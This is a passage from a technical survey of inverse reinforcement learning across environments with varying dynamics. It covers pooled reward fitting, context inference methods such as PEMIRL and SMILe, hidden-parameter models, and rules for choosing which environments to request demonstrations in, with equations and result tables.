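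The test used one environment and a tightly restricted reward. With a freer reward, the detours would be ambiguous, since the hiker may dislike forests or find them hard to cross. Demonstrations from several environments don't necessarily resolve the ambiguity. If each environment's dynamics are free parameters, a change in behaviour can be fitted by adjusting the dynamics instead of the reward, which removes much of the benefit of a second environment. It is safer to estimate the dynamics from separate trials that deliberately include bad actions. If that is impossible, the dynamics should vary between environments only through a few physical parameters, such as friction or mass.

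The expert from the first section kept the old habits in the reversed environment. With separate parameters for the expert's beliefs, the observer can explain this as a failure to notice the reversal, rather than as a sign that the expert cares only about buttons. Both explanations match the data perfectly, so the observer has to decide between them in some other way, such as asking the expert, or giving it time to practise and then recording it again.

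### Reducing the planning cost

A pooled fit takes a lot of computation, mainly because every change to the reward requires solving a planning problem in each environment. Villin and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, which they tested on up to 100 mazes with 49 states each. They suggest, but have not tried, training a single policy for all the environments that takes the dynamics as an input. For larger problems, they propose learning the features with a neural network and keeping the reward as a weighted sum of its last layer. The projection and the curvature calculations would then involve only the weights in that sum.

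Another option is to avoid repeated planning. Tran and colleagues first fit a model of the demonstrators' policies and then solve for the rewards from the recorded transitions, without a model of the environment's dynamics. They do this for many tasks in one environment, but the same two steps also suit one reward in many environments, and the linear system of Rolland and colleagues is a simple version of this approach. It is more sensitive to rare actions than a pooled fit that plans for each candidate reward. If the expert never takes some action in the data, that action's estimated log probability is minus infinity, and the observer has to smooth the estimates before solving for the reward. The pooled fit avoids this problem because its policies give every action some probability.

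*ConTraIRL* (2026) applies neural networks to demonstrations in which both the dynamics and the goal vary. It learns one representation that groups states by their dynamics and another that groups them by their goal, then combines the two for a pairing that never occurred in training. For example, a robot arm might have demonstrations of one goal with a light load and of another goal with a heavy load, and then have to pursue the first goal with the heavy load. In tests on four MuJoCo benchmarks and on simulated assistive robots, the method achieved higher returns than those it was compared with. It needs earlier demonstrations of both the target dynamics and the target goal, so it does not address entirely new dynamics. For those, fitting a single reward to the pooled demonstrations is still more direct, provided that the observer has enough compute for the planning.

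## Inferring the context when demonstrations are unlabelled

A pooled fit requires knowing which environment each demonstration came from, but recordings made outside a laboratory often lack this information. For example, a delivery company might log its vans' steering but not their load weight or the state of the road. The log might also mix drivers on their rounds with drivers going home. The missing label can therefore concern the dynamics, the task or both. The difference matters because the reward changes with the task, but a pooled fit assumes that it stays the same across dynamics.

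### Known environments with missing labels

The easiest case is one where the observer has a model of each of K environments and every expert has the same reward, but nobody recorded where each demonstration took place. The pooled fit then needs only a small change. The probability of a demonstration becomes

Σₖ pₖ × Πₜ πₖ(aₜ|sₜ) Pₖ(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ),

where pₖ is the share of demonstrations from environment k, Pₖ is that environment's dynamics, and πₖ is the policy that is optimal there for the candidate reward. The observer can maximise this by alternating between two steps. The first computes how probable each environment is for each demonstration under the current reward, and the second refits the reward with these probabilities as weights. Statisticians call this expectation-maximisation. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention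 a 2011 method by Monica Babeş-Vroman and colleagues that uses it to group demonstrations by reward. Here the groups would differ in their dynamics and share one reward.

In the two-state example, a single step is enough to tell reliable actions from reversed ones. Telling reliable actions from actions that fail 20% of the time is harder, because 11% of ten-step demonstrations from the unreliable environment contain no failures.

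Suppose the observer has equal numbers of ten-step demonstrations from both environments and labels each one "reliable" unless it contains a failure. The fitted bonus for state 1 is then about 0.9 instead of 1, and the reward includes a spurious preference of about 0.06 for whichever button leads to state 1 when actions are reliable. If the observer also estimates the failure rate from the sorted demonstrations, the estimate is 22%, and both errors roughly double. Longer demonstrations reduce the errors, but more demonstrations do not. Weighting each demonstration by its probability of coming from each environment, instead of assigning it to one, avoids the bias.

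### Learning from many related tasks

Most work on demonstrations of mixed origin studies differences in task rather than in dynamics. Meta-IRL uses demonstrations of many related tasks to learn what their rewards have in common, so that it can infer the reward of a new task from one or a few demonstrations.

*Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (Li and Burdick, 2017) describes an early version, which gives each person a baseline reward that applies to every task. Each task's reward can differ from the baseline, but the method penalizes the difference. In simulated path planning, the baseline was the negative reward for crossing each patch of hilly terrain, and the tasks differed in where the path had to end. Sharing the baseline made the learned rewards considerably more accurate, although the result depended on the form of the penalty.

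Gleave and Habryka use a similar penalty, which pulls every task's reward weights towards their average. On a 9 × 9 grid, their method found a near-optimal policy for a new task after two demonstrations, while ordinary IRL needed at least 50. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) instead learn starting weights for a neural reward network, chosen so that a few gradient steps on some of a task's demonstrations produce a reward that also explains others. In simulated houses not seen in training, with five demonstrations per task, these rewards led to success in 82.6% of tasks, compared with 76.5% when the network started from random weights.

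These methods require labels showing which demonstrations belong to the same task. Without labels, an algorithm can treat the context as a latent variable and infer it from each demonstration.

### How PEMIRL works

The best-known method of this kind is PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning), which Yu, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019). It uses unlabelled demonstrations and a simulator in which the learner can practise. The context m is a short list of numbers that represents the task, such as the position of a goal in a maze. Yu and colleagues assume that the dynamics do not depend on m, so the goals vary during training while the dynamics stay the same.

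The method trains three components together:

- The inference network, q(m|τ), takes a demonstration τ and returns a probability distribution over contexts.
- The reward takes the context as an extra input. It has the form f(s,s',m) = r(s,m) + γh(s',m) − h(s,m), where r is the reward proper and h is a shaping network.
- The policy, π(a|s,m), takes the same context.

The adversarial loss is that of Fu and colleagues, with m as an extra input. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

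D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s,m)).

Training raises D on the expert's steps and lowers it on the learner's. The learner's policy is trained to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, the learned reward plus the usual bonus for randomness. At equilibrium, the policy behaves like the expert, and f is a reward that accounts for that behaviour.

This loss alone does not force the networks to use m. The inference network could return meaningless numbers, and the reward and policy could ignore them and settle on an average of all the tasks. In a maze with many goals, the average reward would favour the middle of the goals. Yu and colleagues therefore add a term based on mutual information, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about the context that produced it. They cannot compute the mutual information directly, so they use

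L_info = the average of log q(m|τ), for trajectories τ that the model generates with context m.

This is high when the inference network can recover the context from the behaviour. It has no effect if the reward ignores m, because the trajectories then contain no information about the context.

Yu and colleagues derive L_info from a constrained problem. They maximise the mutual information under two conditions. The model's trajectories must match the expert's for each context, and q must match the true probability of each context given a trajectory. They add both conditions to the objective with a weight of 1 each, and the terms that cannot be computed then cancel. The remaining terms are the matching condition on trajectories, which the adversarial loss handles, and L_info.

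L_info updates both the inference network and the reward. The inference network learns by ordinary prediction, recovering the contexts of generated trajectories for which the context is known. The reward update raises f along trajectories from which the inference network recovers the context unusually well, and lowers f along the others. Both updates use trajectories from the current policy instead of the optimal policy for the current reward. The proof that this is valid assumes deterministic dynamics and a policy trained to optimality, which in practice holds only approximately.

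One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw two batches of unlabelled demonstrations.
2. Infer a context for each demonstration in the first batch.
3. Run the policy in the simulator with each of these contexts, holding the context fixed for the whole run.
4. Update the inference network and the reward to increase L_info on these runs.
5. Infer contexts for the second batch, and train the discriminator to distinguish those demonstrations from the runs.
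6. Update the policy on the reward from the discriminator.

At test time, the method infers the context from one demonstration of a new task, inserts that context into the reward and trains a new policy. The published procedure trains this policy on f, including the shaping terms. These terms are harmless even under new dynamics because they depend on the states the agent reaches.

### The shifted maze and the disabled ant

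Yu and colleagues tested the learned reward in two settings adapted from Fu and colleagues. In the first, a point in a maze has to get past a barrier to reach a goal. In the second, a simulated four-legged ant has to walk forwards or backwards. They gave the method a demonstration under the original dynamics. They then changed the dynamics, by moving the barrier to the other side of the maze or by shortening and disabling the ant's two front legs, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The table shows average returns, where higher is better.

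| | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL's original policy, without retraining | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| New policy trained on the adversarial IRL reward | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy trained on the PEMIRL reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

The original policy kept heading for the side of the maze where the gap used to be. Retraining on the PEMIRL reward closed 84% of the difference between that policy and the expert in the maze, and 53% with the ant. In the maze, learning from the PEMIRL reward took 5.4 million simulation steps, compared with 4 million for the true reward.

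Further tests in the maze support the mutual-information term, since removing it lowered the return from −14.13 to −39.24. The full method's −14.13 is worse than the −9.04 in the main results for what appears to be the same test, but still far better than adversarial IRL's return. The size of the context mattered less, with returns of −10.58, −14.13 and −15.41 for contexts of one, three and five numbers, although the true task had three. With random noise in the movements, PEMIRL scored −17.39, against −30.58 for a policy that imitated the demonstration.

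These results show that a reward inferred from one unlabelled demonstration can still be useful after the dynamics change. Every training demonstration came from the same dynamics, so the results are not evidence about pooling demonstrations across dynamics, and there was no second environment to rule out a shaped reward. Making r depend only on the state probably protects the PEMIRL reward from shaping, and Fu and colleagues had already used this restriction successfully with a single environment.

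The comparison with adversarial IRL does not isolate the effect of the dynamics either. That method had to fit one reward to demonstrations of many goals, so it learned an average across goals and did poorly even in the original maze, scoring −18.15 against PEMIRL's −7.37. Measuring the value of pooling would require two learners with the same goal information and the same number of demonstrations, only one of which learns from several barrier positions.

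The tests also don't cover demonstrations from changed dynamics, which real data would include. The inference network only ever received demonstrations from the original dynamics, so a path demonstrated in the shifted maze would look unlike anything in training, and the network might infer the wrong goal.

### Methods that vary the dynamics during training

Two other methods come closer to pooling. In *SMILe*, Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019) train a discriminator and a policy that both receive a summary of one or more demonstrations. The goal varies in three of their experiments, but in the fourth they randomise the dynamics of a two-legged robot, Walker, with 50 settings for training and 25 others for testing. On a scale where 0 is the score of a policy trained only on the standard robot and 1 is that of an expert trained for the particular setting, SMILe scored 0.71 when given one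 demonstration. It scored 0.74 when it learned from the expert's states without the actions. Copying the expert's actions scored −0.40.

*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) extends PEMIRL's approach to long tasks by splitting the policy into reusable skills. The method trains on unlabelled demonstrations. In one experiment, the robot's mass varies while its target speeds stay the same. The method scored 358 on new masses, compared with 400 for the expert and 225 for a version without the context.

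The next table compares these methods with the others in what they vary.

| Method | Varies in training | Varies at test | Task labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL | Goals | Goals, then dynamics after the demonstration | No |
| SMILe | Goals in three experiments, dynamics in one | New values of the same | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Goals, objects and their arrangement | New tasks, rearranged objects, unseen houses | Yes |
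| Gleave and Habryka | Rewards | Rewards, with few demonstrations of the target task | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Goals, speeds or order of subtasks in three experiments, body mass in one | New values in the robot-movement experiments | No |
| Tran and colleagues | Rewards, one per agent | Dynamics | Yes |

In the table, only the two Walker experiments isolate a change in dynamics during training. They show that a context can give a policy enough information about the dynamics to adapt. SMILe uses a demonstration as the context, while Chen and colleagues supply the context variable directly at test time.

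However, neither experiment tests whether varying the dynamics led to a better reward. Both evaluate the policy that the algorithm trained alongside the reward, and that policy can perform well even if the reward is poor. Gleave and Habryka found that a new policy trained on the reward network from adversarial IRL failed from most random starting points, even when the original policy performed well.

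In both methods, the learned reward also depends on the context. SMILe's single discriminator network takes the context as input, and Chen and colleagues write the reward as a function of state, action and context. Their comparison without a context does not show that the reward needs the context, because it removes the context from the policy too. A policy without information about the robot's mass must compromise between light and heavy robots, whatever the reward.

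### Models of hidden dynamics

Research on ordinary reinforcement learning is a better starting point because it has long separated changes in dynamics from changes in reward. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) describes a family of environments that differ in a few unobserved numbers, such as the weight and length of a baseball bat. These numbers affect the transition probabilities but not the reward, since the agent wants to swing the bat whatever its weight and length. They stay fixed during a task, and the agent knows when a new task begins.

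Their algorithm predicts the change in each state variable as a weighted sum of functions. Only the weights differ between instances of the task, so after learning the functions from several instances, the algorithm needs to estimate only a few weights to predict a new instance. They tested this on a pole balanced on a cart, with varying pole masses and lengths. Compared with one model fitted to all the poles together, the algorithm reduced the error for one of the four state variables from 0.000015 to 0.0000025, although the overall error hardly changed.

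They also note that the same policy is best for every pole in this test, such as moving the cart to the left if the pole falls to the left. A context can therefore be easy to infer but of little use for learning the reward. An expert that always chose the best action would balance every pole the same way, so its demonstrations would show nothing about how it trades off one goal against another.

Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020), in *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, allow both the dynamics and the reward to vary, and compare two designs. The first feeds a single context to both the dynamics model and the reward model. The second gives each model only its own context, and the choice of action depends on both contexts. For example, a robot arm might carry an unknown load, which changes the dynamics, to an unknown place, which changes the reward.

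Perez and colleagues argue that separating the contexts is more efficient. If three independent factors take ten values each, a joint context has to cover 1,000 combinations, while separate contexts have to cover only 30 values. But someone has to specify in advance which factors affect the dynamics and which affect the reward, and Perez and colleagues leave learning this division to future work.

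Recent methods for inferring hidden dynamics are also mostly about control with a given reward:

- *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) detects changes in the dynamics during an episode, whereas much earlier work assumes that the hidden parameters stay fixed until the episode ends.
- *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) infers the context from a short window of recent history. It trains the inference network to give similar contexts to segments recorded under the same dynamics, so it needs to know which segments belong together.
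- *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) learns the context by predicting how a robot's movements depart from an existing model. It then freezes the inference network and gives the same context to the policy and the dynamics model.

The context can change during a demonstration. If a van drives from a dry road onto ice, a single context for the whole trip describes neither part correctly, so the observer should split the recording. A driver who has not yet noticed the ice also drives as if the road were still dry, so the first few seconds after the change can cause errors in a fit that assumes the expert has already adapted.

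The third method's inference network learns from prediction errors in the robot's movements, so training does not directly push it to encode what anyone wants. This feature is worth borrowing for IRL, because a network that learns from the expert's actions could mistake a cautious driver for an icy road, the same ambiguity as in the hiker's detours around the forest. Inferring the context from how the van responds to the brakes discards some information but avoids this problem.

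### Which networks should receive the dynamics context

What follows is a deduction from the formula of Cao and colleagues, not a result that the papers on meta-IRL state. Let z be a context that says which dynamics produced a demonstration. For an entropy-regularised expert, the reward satisfies

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s,z) + v(s,z) − γE_z[v(s',z)].

The policy, the value function v and the average over next states all depend on z, but the reward on the left has to be the same for every z.

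If the reward network also receives z, the left side becomes r(s,a,z) and the requirement no longer applies. For each context, the network can add any shaping term that belongs to that context's dynamics without making any demonstration less probable. The network can therefore combine any rewards that fit the environments individually, whereas a shared reward must lie in the intersection of the environments' sets. With K environments and n states, this leaves Kn numbers undetermined, compared with only the constant for a shared reward when the environments pass the rank test.

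The policy and the shaping network, on the other hand, need z, because the expert's behaviour and the value of a state both change with the dynamics. Kleine Buening and colleagues gave each labelled environment its own shaping network, and a single one with z as an input does the same job when the labels are missing. If the goals vary as well, the reward should receive a separate goal context m:

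f(s,a,s',m,z) = r(s,a,m) + γh(s',m,z) − h(s,m,z).

| Component | Goal context m | Dynamics context z |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | No | Yes |
| Policy | Yes | Yes |
| Shaping network | Yes | Yes |
| Reward network | Yes | No |

The second design of Perez and colleagues makes the same division, but it matters more in IRL, where nobody observes the reward and the data therefore cannot correct a spurious dependence on z. Their agent observes its rewards, so it can correct a reward model that wrongly depends on the dynamics. The closest precedent in IRL is *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024), which feeds a learned transition model into the shaping term and proves that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Its purpose is to improve learning in stochastic environments, not to share one reward across several environments.

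A state-only reward already excludes most shaping, which helps when the expert's true reward depends only on the state. Otherwise, letting the reward depend on z can still introduce errors. The earlier two-state expert, for example, gains 1 in state 1 and loses 0.5 for pressing "switch". A shared state-only reward, fitted to both the reliable and the reversed environment, gives state 1 a bonus of 1.04. If the reward also receives z, the errors in the two environments no longer offset each other, and the same data give a bonus of 1.53 in the reliable environment and 0.63 in the reversed one.

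Even a neural network that gives similar outputs for similar contexts can easily represent a different shaping term for each one, because value functions, and the shaping terms built from them, tend to change gradually as friction or mass changes. Penalizing the reward's dependence on z, much as Li and Burdick penalize departures from the baseline, is more effective than relying on the network's smoothness. As the penalty grows, the fit approaches a shared reward.

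A context-dependent reward also requires a value of z in unseen dynamics. If that value lies outside the range of the training contexts, the network has to extrapolate, and the reward may be unreliable. PEMIRL avoids this problem because its context describes only the goal, which does not change when the barrier moves. A shared reward does not take z as an input, so it avoids the problem too.

The penalty for an action can depend on the dynamics, for example if a heavier load makes each movement more tiring. A measured quantity such as the energy used is again a safer input to the reward than z. The reward function then stays the same while its inputs change with the load.

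### Training on goals and dynamics together

Adding z to PEMIRL without changing its losses could undo this separation. The mutual-information term encourages a reward that makes different contexts produce recognisably different behaviour. This is useful when the contexts differ in their goals, but when they differ only in their dynamics, it can push apart rewards that should be equal. The term does no harm if the transitions already reveal the dynamics clearly, because it has little left to improve. But when the dynamics differ only subtly, giving two contexts different rewards may be the easiest way to make them distinguishable. The term should therefore apply only to m, and the network that infers z should learn by predicting the next state.

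Information about the dynamics can still reach the reward through m, because the network that infers the goal reads the whole demonstration, including how the environment responded. An observer can check for this by trying to predict z from m. If the prediction works well, the goal network may have encoded the dynamics, in which case the observer can penalise this. Alternatively, the goals and the dynamics may be related in the data, for example because the vans make deliveries by day and drive home at night on icy roads.

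In the second case, changing the networks will not solve the problem. If every delivery took place on a dry road and every trip home on ice, each reward was demonstrated under only one set of dynamics and is as ambiguous as in ordinary IRL. Pooling across dynamics requires some goals to appear under several dynamics, and the rank test then applies to each goal separately.

The problem is partly solvable if the rewards share most of their terms. Suppose the driver dislikes harsh braking equally on every trip, and only a bonus at the destination differs. The demonstrations on dry and icy roads can then jointly constrain the shared part, as long as no combination of destination bonuses can reproduce the remaining shaping terms. But it is usually simpler to collect a few deliveries on ice and record the road conditions. Even a small labelled set shows whether the inferred contexts correspond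 to real differences in dynamics, which the unlabelled demonstrations alone cannot confirm.

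## Choosing the environments in which to ask for demonstrations

Someone who still has to collect demonstrations can often choose the environments in which to collect them. Changing the environment is usually much easier than recording another demonstration, and good choices reduce the number of demonstrations needed. They can also determine parts of the reward that more data from the wrong environments would leave undetermined.

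### A binary search for the reward

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) starts with a learner that can set any task. In each task, the human acts optimally for the reward θ(s) + R(s). θ, which might reward courtesy towards other drivers, is private to the human and the same in every task. R, which might reward parking, is specific to the task and known to the learner.

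The learner uses one simple environment throughout. A reference state has a total reward of zero, and nobody can leave it. In every other state, one action stays there forever and another moves to the reference state. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a task reward R(s) for every state.
2. Observe where the human stays and where the human leaves. Staying in s means that θ(s) is at least −R(s), and leaving means that it is at most −R(s).
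3. Set the next R(s) so that −R(s) is the midpoint of the values still possible for θ(s).

Each round halves the range of possible values in every state at once. If θ lies between −1 and 1, seven rounds are enough to find it to within 0.01 in every state, regardless of the number of states. Reaching an error of ε requires on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations. However, a "demonstration" here shows the human's behaviour from every starting state. If each recording showed behaviour from only one starting state, the learner would need at least one recording per state in each round.

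This procedure varies the task and keeps the dynamics fixed. The learner knows the part that varies, so there is still only one unknown reward, unlike in the multi-task methods of earlier sections. A similar search can vary only the dynamics. Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the learner can choose any dynamics, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states.

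A search over 1,000 states can start with a knockout tournament, in which the expert chooses which state in each pair to stay in forever. This finds the best and worst states in ten rounds, each using one environment. Then, in every other state, the expert chooses between staying there forever and a lottery that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. If the expert is indifferent at p = 0.37, the state's reward lies 37% of the way from the worst to the best. A binary search over p takes about ten more rounds to reach an accuracy of 0.001, so about 20 environments are enough. The search can't determine the unit of the reward, because an expert that always takes the best action behaves the same if all its rewards double.

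Few experimenters can send a driver to the worst possible state with a chosen probability. Amin and colleagues consider the other extreme, where the agent has no choice of tasks. It proposes a policy for each task it is given, and receives a demonstration only when it makes a mistake, meaning that its policy loses more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and chooses its policy using the reward at the centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent encloses the remaining half in a new, smaller one. With d unknown reward values, it makes at most 2d(d+1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is about 1,060 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

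When the agent cannot choose its tasks, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε) in the worst case, so the number of mistakes must grow with the number of states. Even an agent that has stopped making mistakes may not know the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, the agent can keep copying the first demonstration and learn nothing more about θ.

Most real cases fall in between, with the learner choosing from a list of available environments. Here, Amin and Singh showed that a greedy rule, which always picks the environment expected to add the most new information, is within logarithmic factors of the best possible selection. Greedy selection works well because an environment adds less information once the learner has observed similar ones.

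### Where the current estimate should do worst

A greedy rule needs a measure of what an environment promises. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the loss that the learner should expect there because it is unsure of the reward. Their method, which they call environment design, works as follows:

1. Sample rewards in proportion to how plausible they are after the demonstrations so far.
2. For each candidate environment, find the policy with the smallest average loss over these rewards. This is the policy that is optimal for the average of the sampled rewards, because an agent's total is linear in the reward.
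3. Ask for the next demonstration in the environment where this smallest average loss is largest.

Suppose two rewards are equally plausible in the two-state example, one that gives 1 in state 1 and one that gives 1 in state 0. With reliable actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a random starting state, an agent that knew the reward would collect 9.5 on average, while one that didn't could expect only 5 whatever it did, so the expected loss is 4.5. Where the state changes regardless of the agent's actions, the expected loss is zero. The rule therefore selects the reliable environment for the demonstration. If the expert rarely makes mistakes, its first move there identifies the correct reward with near certainty.

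The rule ignores uncertainty that makes no difference to behaviour in any available environment, such as the reward of a room that no good policy enters. This reduces the number of demonstrations needed, as long as the available environments include the kinds in which the agent will work.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested the rule on a maze with three goal squares, worth 1 each, and strips of lava, worth −1. The learner could add, remove or move obstacles between rounds and saw two demonstrations per maze. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner could not locate the other two. When the learner chose the mazes, it located all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds. With three mazes whose obstacles were placed at random, it did not find all the goals. Choosing the mazes helps because a new obstacle in front of a known goal makes the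 expert go to another one. These results are illustrations rather than averages over many runs.

The results are less uniform for the walking robots and the continuous maze. The learner chose 5 environments (10 in the maze) from a list of 20, again with 50 demonstrations in total. Sampling plausible rewards took too much computation, so the method instead used a set of rewards, each fitted separately to one of the environments visited. The table compares the average returns in the ten test environments with the earlier results for random environments, on the same scale, where 100 is the expert's level.

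| Task | Random environments | Chosen environments |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 53 ± 12 | 71 ± 2 |
| Hopper | 56 ± 4 | 52 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 40 ± 11 | 35 ± 13 |
| Swimmer | 53 ± 5 | 69 ± 12 |

Choosing the environments probably helped in the maze and possibly on Swimmer, but had no measurable effect on the other two tasks. A new wall changes the expert's route completely, while a change in gravity or body size may require much the same gait, so there may be less to gain from choosing the right environment. Rewards fitted separately to single environments are also a poor substitute for a sample of plausible rewards, because shaping alone can make them differ.

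The method requires a lot of computation because it has to plan in every candidate environment for every reward in the collection. The number of planning problems therefore grows with the square of the number of rounds.

*AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, 2024) generates environments using the entropy of the expert's behaviour instead of an expected loss. It looks for environments where this entropy is highest, meaning that the behaviour is hard to predict in advance. If the expert always takes the best action, its behaviour is unpredictable only because the reward is uncertain, so watching it is informative. With a more erratic expert, the criterion would have to subtract the unpredictability that would remain even if the reward were known. The paper reports theoretical and experimental evidence that the method finds informative environments efficiently.

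### Measuring what an environment would reveal

Villin and colleagues base their rule on curvature, introduced earlier as a measure of how strongly a change in the reward affects the expert's behaviour. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and calculate an information matrix for each environment. At each step of a simulated trajectory, they calculate how much the chosen action changes the expected future total of each feature, compared with the average action in that state. They sum these differences over the trajectory to get a vector A. The information matrix is the average of AAᵀ over trajectories, divided by λ.

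The information that the matrix H gives about a direction x of the reward is then xᵀHx. Information from separate demonstrations adds up. The gain from an environment is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the information one more round there would provide to the information collected so far.

In a small version of the two-state example, the expert starts in state 0 and presses one button. It earns b if it ends in state 1, and c for pressing "switch", where c may be negative. Let λ = 1, and suppose b and c are small, so the expert presses the two buttons about equally often. The observer has one demonstration with reliable actions and one with actions that fail 20% of the time.

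| Environment | Preference for "switch" | Gain now | Gain after one demonstration with reversed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable actions | b + c | 1 | 0.62 |
| Actions fail 20% of the time | 0.6b + c | 1 | 0.40 |
| Actions fail half the time | c | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Reversed actions | c − b | 41 | 0.98 |

The first two environments both reveal roughly the sum of b and c, so the observer knows little about how that sum divides between b and c. One press with reversed actions provides 41 times as much information about the least certain direction as the two existing demonstrations together. After the observer sees that press, no environment has a gain above 1.

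Villin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the loss in each environment is at most its gain times a factor that is the same for all environments, so the environment with the largest gain has the worst guarantee. Choosing that environment resembles the rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues but requires much less computation. The fit already produces the policies needed to estimate the information matrices, so the selection requires no additional planning.

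### The warm-up and the selection rule

Because the information matrices depend on the unknown reward, a wrong early estimate could make an environment look more or less informative than it is. Villin and colleagues therefore divide the budget into two phases:

1. In the warm-up, ask for demonstrations in each available environment in turn (a round-robin), whatever they show.
2. After that, fit the reward, estimate every environment's gain, ask for demonstrations where it is largest, and repeat.

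The warm-up should last until the observer has a minimum amount of information about every direction that the environments can reveal. The theorem then guarantees that estimated gains are correct up to a constant factor. But the required amount of information grows with the fourth power of the length of a demonstration. In the paper's experiments, demonstrations last 100 steps and λ is 0.05, so the formula requires more than a billion demonstrations. The experiments allowed only 100 and used a third of them for the warm-up instead of following the formula.

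The experiments also used a version that replaces the largest ratio with a log-determinant, which accounts for all directions rather than only the least known one. The guarantees hold for both versions. On one type of random problem, described below, the largest-ratio version had a loss of 15.23 on new environments, compared with 12.63 for the log-determinant version.

### The two guarantees

The first guarantee concerns the environments on the list. If the warm-up takes up at most half of the budget, then with high probability the loss in every one of them is at most of order

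d* × d_U / N,

apart from logarithmic factors. N is the total number of demonstrations, and d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the environments can jointly reveal. The effective dimension d* also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are, and equals λd_U when the dynamics are deterministic. The number of environments on the list does not appear, although a longer list can lengthen the warm-up.

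The proof uses the determinant of the collected information, which every round in an environment with a large gain must increase by a large factor. The logarithm of this determinant can grow only by about d_U times the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, so large gains cannot continue for long. An environment's gain never rises as data accumulate, and the rule always picks an environment whose gain is nearly the largest, so after k active rounds every remaining gain is at most of order d_U/k.

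The guarantee for a round-robin has the number of environments in place of d_U. For example, if only one of 1,000 environments is informative, a round-robin visits it once in 1,000 rounds. The guarantee for active selection is therefore better only when there are more than d_U environments. Neither set of experiments below is likely to meet this condition, since one has 10 environments for a reward with 100 entries, and the other has at most 100 environments for 245 entries. Active selection does have an advantage in those experiments, but this theorem does not explain it.

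The second guarantee covers unseen dynamics and adds a bias to the loss. The bias is determined by how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions of the reward that can't be learned from any environment on the list. In the earlier weather example, the expert's preference for wet or dry weather was such a direction.

Only a better list of environments can reduce this bias, not more demonstrations from the same list. One can check the list against plausible target environments before recording any demonstrations, as with the transfer test of Rolland and colleagues. Even without bias, the loss in a new environment can be larger than in the listed ones if the new environment depends heavily on directions that the listed ones reveal only weakly.

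### Ten random environments, tested on 1,000 others

To test the rule, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. The expert gave 100 demonstrations, one per round. When all ten environments revealed the same things about the reward, the learner's choice among them made no difference. The choice mattered most in sets they call arbitrarily diverse, where some environments resemble each other and others stand apart. In these sets, round-robin selection ended with about three times the worst-case loss of active selection on the ten training environments.

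Villin and colleagues then trained policies on the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The training environments were deterministic, but in the new ones each action could lead to several states. The table gives the largest loss across the 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "uniformly diverse" sets, they aimed for equal differences between all pairs of environments.

| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
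|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Adversarial imitation in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

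In the uniformly diverse sets, pooling demonstrations greatly reduced the loss, and the method of selecting environments hardly mattered. A round-robin had about a fifth of the loss of behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without learning a reward. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the round-robin was barely better than cloning, with a loss of 19.59 compared with 20.01.

The round-robin does worse partly because it takes ten demonstrations from each environment, however little they contribute. Active selection concentrated on the five environments most similar to the rest and on the most isolated one, and largely skipped the other four. If those four added little, the round-robin wasted about 40% of its demonstrations. If loss is also inversely proportional to the number of useful demonstrations, the round-robin's loss would be about 1.7 times that of active selection. The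 actual ratio was 1.55. The isolated environment probably also matters a great deal, because it may be the only one that reveals some direction of the reward. The table reports the worst of 1,000 losses, so a single poorly estimated direction can determine the result.

The test also suited cloning better than reversing the controls would have. In the new environments, an action typically leads to one of about six next states, so actions differ less in where they lead. Each action's immediate reward therefore matters more, and a cloned policy still partly reflects that reward. IRL in one environment did worse than cloning in both columns, probably because planning with a wrong shaping term can lead an agent steadily towards the wrong states.

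Neither explanation accounts for the difference between the two columns. Even active selection lost more than four times as much after training on the arbitrarily diverse sets, so those sets must contain less usable information about the new environments, or reveal it only weakly. Principal angles between pairs would have suggested the opposite, because the second angle averaged 33° in the arbitrarily diverse sets but only about 2° in the uniformly diverse ones, even though the target in the search for uniform sets was 45°. Pairwise angles were misleading in the same way for the building with ten rooms.

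### Mazes without a way to the goal

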